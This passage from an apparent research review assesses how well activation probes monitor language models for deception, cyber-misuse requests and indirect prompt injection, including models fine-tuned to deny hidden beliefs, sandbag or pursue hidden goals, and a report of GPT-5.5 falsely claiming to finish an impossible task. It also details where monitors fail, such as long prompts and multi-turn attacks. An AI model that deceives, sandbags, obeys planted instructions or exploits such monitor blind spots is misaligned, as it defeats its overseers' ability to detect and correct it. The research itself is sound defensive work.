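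Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in a dataset of wrong answers given under this kind of pressure. Its labels differed from the dataset's for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. It also flagged close to a third of the underlying expert questions as having a wrong, missing or ambiguous answer in the answer key. The model will have made some mistakes, but a manual spot check found a similarly high error rate.

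To get more reliable examples, the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The models reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers could keep only the denials where the reasoning showed that the model believed otherwise.

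They compared an Apollo-style probe with one that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

| Probe | Instructed lies, balanced accuracy | Trained denials, balanced accuracy | Instructed lies, AUROC | Trained denials, AUROC |
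|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

To find the cause, Cooney and colleagues gave the original model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the new kind of lie alone was enough to make it fail. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning was why it did worse on the trained models.

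Better probes have since done well on some of these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the models and one of their own, and reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight. The probes scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. They read several layers and had far more training data than the earlier probes, so it isn't clear which change helped most. A much simpler measure, the model's own probability of admitting the lie when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

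The mathematics model's low score may again be due to a labeling problem. When Hollinsworth and colleagues included an example of the model's deliberate failure in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Without that example, the model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal, in which case its denial was honest.

### Misuse of Gemini

It is easier to establish whether a request asks for help with a cyber-attack, because security experts can read the request and label it. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose each threshold on separate validation data. They measured errors on types of data that differed from both the training and validation data. All of the data concerned cybersecurity or programming, so the study mostly tested how the probes handled changes in format.

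The table shows some of their results. An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns the weights. The windowed version takes this average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, while the maximum probe uses the highest single-token scores. The long prompts contained entire code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts |
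|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Maximum probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

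Long prompts hurt the probes' performance far more than any other change in the data, with the averaged linear probe affected most. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe performed nearly as well without any long training data. Conversations that become malicious over several turns remained difficult for all the probes, even though the training data included some.

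The probes' thresholds were set using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, but most probes still wrongly flagged about 1% or fewer of the short harmless coding prompts in the test. These experiments informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

### Prompt injection across attacks and languages

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as emails or web pages. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained such an instruction. The probes used the model's activations from just before the agent began its next response.

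The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work and similar tasks, and eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each setting combined a set of tasks, a type of attack and a version of the agent's general instructions. They trained on eight settings and tested on sixteen in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on the test settings.

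Further tests on Qwen3-8B used data that differed more from the training data. A probe trained on English scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the benchmark, compared with 0.976 for one trained on Chinese. On the English version, the Chinese-trained probe scored 0.953, compared with 0.975 for the English-trained one. The English-trained probe scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn.

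The probe relied more on shortcuts when its training set was small. With few examples, it quickly learned to classify its training data but did worse on new settings, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. Still, a probe trained on 256 examples reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the sixteen new settings.

The labels record only whether the agent had read an attack, not whether it obeyed. Qwen3.5-27B carried a strong signal of exposure, yet attacks on it succeeded 34.6% of the time in difficult settings. When the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, and the success rate fell to zero. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 47.2% to 2.9%.

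### Properties of the input and of the model's intent

Prompt-injection probes transferred far better than most deception probes, perhaps because they detect something in the text itself. When Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other models into Qwen3-8B, its probe did about as well as each model's own probe had. Any competent reader can notice a planted instruction, but a concealed belief exists only in the model that holds it. Fine-tuning or a change of role could alter how that model represents the belief.

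Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations transferred better than its probes for harmful replies, which fits this pattern. The Gemini results don't fit, because an attack request is also a property of the input, yet the averaged probe missed 99% of attack requests in long prompts. How a probe combines tokens can matter more than what it is trained to detect.

Signals of a model's own belief can also transfer well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the visible text didn't reveal which. A probe trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in a conversation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

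The same paper shows how such a signal can depend on context. One model recommended a fictional cloud company, but only when its prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials that it had this goal, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With a prompt describing a free-tier customer, the probe caught only 2%, possibly because the model did not believe it had the goal in that role. An audit that used only the free-tier prompt would have missed the goal.

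Some results described as deception detection concern properties of the text a model reads. The probes in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts written by Gemini. They can detect that a transcript contains a falsification, but they cannot detect what Gemini was representing when it wrote the transcript.

Monitors for properties of the input have transferred better so far than monitors for deception, but nobody has compared the two fairly. The deception tests changed the kind of lie and the format at the same time, and many of their labels are doubtful. A fairer test would run two probes on the same agent transcripts, one for whether the agent has read an attack and one for whether it is about to obey it.

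### When a fixed threshold moves to new data

AUROC stays the same if every score in a new domain rises or falls by the same amount, but the alarm threshold stays fixed. Such shifts can arise easily. For example, if formal legal wording lies partly along the probe's direction, it raises the score of every legal document, honest or not.

Suppose that in the training domain, scores for honest replies follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for deceptive replies follow a similar curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 falsely flags 1% of honest replies.

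| Data | Honest mean | Deceptive mean | AUROC | False alarms | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| New domain, lower scores | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| New domain, higher scores | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 20% | 99% |

In the lower-scoring domain, the monitor misses four-fifths of the deception and rarely raises an alarm, so nothing appears wrong. In the higher-scoring domain, 10,000 honest replies trigger about 2,000 alarms instead of 100, and reviewers may soon stop paying attention.

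The maximum probe on Gemini had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short coding prompts and 82.1% on long ones. The probe uses the highest score of any token, so a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

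A strict threshold can also produce a poor result without any shift. On the trained denials, the Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Under the same normal-curve assumptions, a detector with that AUROC catches about 9% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The strict threshold alone would account for most of the gap between the two measures.

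A shift in scores is easy to correct if nearly all the traffic in the new domain is honest. The developer can collect unlabelled replies there and reset the threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm, which in the example would restore the 75%. Resetting the threshold doesn't help if the monitor has become worse at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones. Published detection rates can also include a correction that a developer has yet to make. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their agent tests using harmless steps from those same tests.

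### How much the remedies help

The best results came from varied training data, but the evidence doesn't show that the variety caused them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on sets of about 3,000 to 153,000 examples, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the largest size. Every set drew equally on all 28 families of material, so the experiment shows that more examples help but doesn't test whether more kinds of material do. Nearly all of the text came from models other than the ones they probed, which supports Kirch and colleagues' finding that artificial responses aren't the main obstacle.

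On BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, the best probe reached 0.980, compared with 0.976 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. But the probe's result depended on the follow-up question. Asking the agent whether it had worked towards a hidden side task gave usable results, while vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes. A developer who doesn't know what kind of sabotage to expect may not be able to write a question that specific.

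Other attempts to add variety to the training data had less effect. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe with a wider range of honest and deceptive instructions. Median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains in some models and large losses in others. In the prompt-injection experiments, a probe for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 already transferred well after training on a single setting, scoring 0.944, so there was little room for variety to help, and training on eight settings raised the score only to 0.949.

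After using sandbagging labels to find directions that transfer, Yoo and Skapars tried to find them without any examples from the new dataset. For each of the same 100 directions, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that received the highest rating in two separate runs and trained a new probe on only those.

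The last column of the table gives the share of the gap between the original and label-guided probes that the new probe closed.

| Test | Original probe | New probe | Label-guided probe | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

A third dataset, also about insider trading, was uninformative because the original probe already scored 0.874. The 19 directions with the most variation worked much less well than the 19 best-rated ones, so the descriptions contained useful information. Choosing the directions the original probe relied on most did not improve on that probe.

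The gain on insider trading is large for a method that needs no new labels. The new probe is still too weak to serve as a monitor for sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data. These results come from one model and one training set, so it isn't known whether the method works on larger models.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception a developer is worried about, rather than looking for a universal detector. Over ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because they used the test labels to choose. When they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16 probes.

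A further test used artificial examples of each of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12. But several kinds were easy for many of the probes, including those meant for other kinds, so part of what the probes detect seems to be shared. On the dataset where the standard probe had done worst, scoring 0.374, even a matched probe scored only 0.697. Matching also doesn't help with kinds of deception that nobody thought to include.

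Another approach is to add a second check for prompts where the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's score in clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. The second check can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as low, as the averaged probe may do when the attack is a small part of a long prompt, because that prompt is never sent to the language model.

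### Testing by domain and difficulty

None of these experiments varied domain and difficulty separately. A test that did so could give agents the same kind of task, such as summarising records for a client, in accounting, contract law, chemistry and software. Researchers could make the task harder by increasing the number of records the agent has to combine, and add irrelevant records to the easy version to keep the length the same. Some summaries would contain a statement the agent knew to be false.

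For each domain and difficulty level, researchers would compare three probes: one trained on easy cases from that domain, one trained on hard cases from it, and one trained on all the other domains. They would also test a classifier that reads only the text, to measure how much the activations add. Besides AUROC, they would need to report the share of deception caught at a threshold set on easy, familiar material.

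Tests on hard tasks also need to include summaries that are wrong by accident, which tests on easy tasks can mostly omit, because an agent makes more honest mistakes on hard material. Without them, a probe that detects error or difficulty would look like one that detects deception.

With 1,000 honest summaries, an observed false-alarm rate of 1% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Using that many for each combination of four domains and two levels would require 8,000 honest summaries, plus any deceptive ones.

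The bigger obstacle is labelling the hard cases. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They focus on AI systems that do safety research, but the same applies to much expert work. They argue that training a model for human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A test set labelled by similar reviewers would contain too few of those mistakes or label them as correct, so a monitor's score on it would be a poor measure of performance on the cases that matter most.

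Two methods partly avoid this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled a statement as a knowing falsehood if it contradicted clear evidence earlier in the same transcript, such as the output of a tool. A researcher can check for such a contradiction without expertise in the task's subject, even when the task is difficult. Researchers can also set impossible tasks, since any claim to have completed one must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

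Both methods depend on a fact that someone can look up or arrange in advance. But qualified auditors may disagree about whether a set of accounts misleads investors, because that is a matter of judgement. Even if they agreed, the researchers would still need evidence that the model had reached the same conclusion before it wrote the summary.
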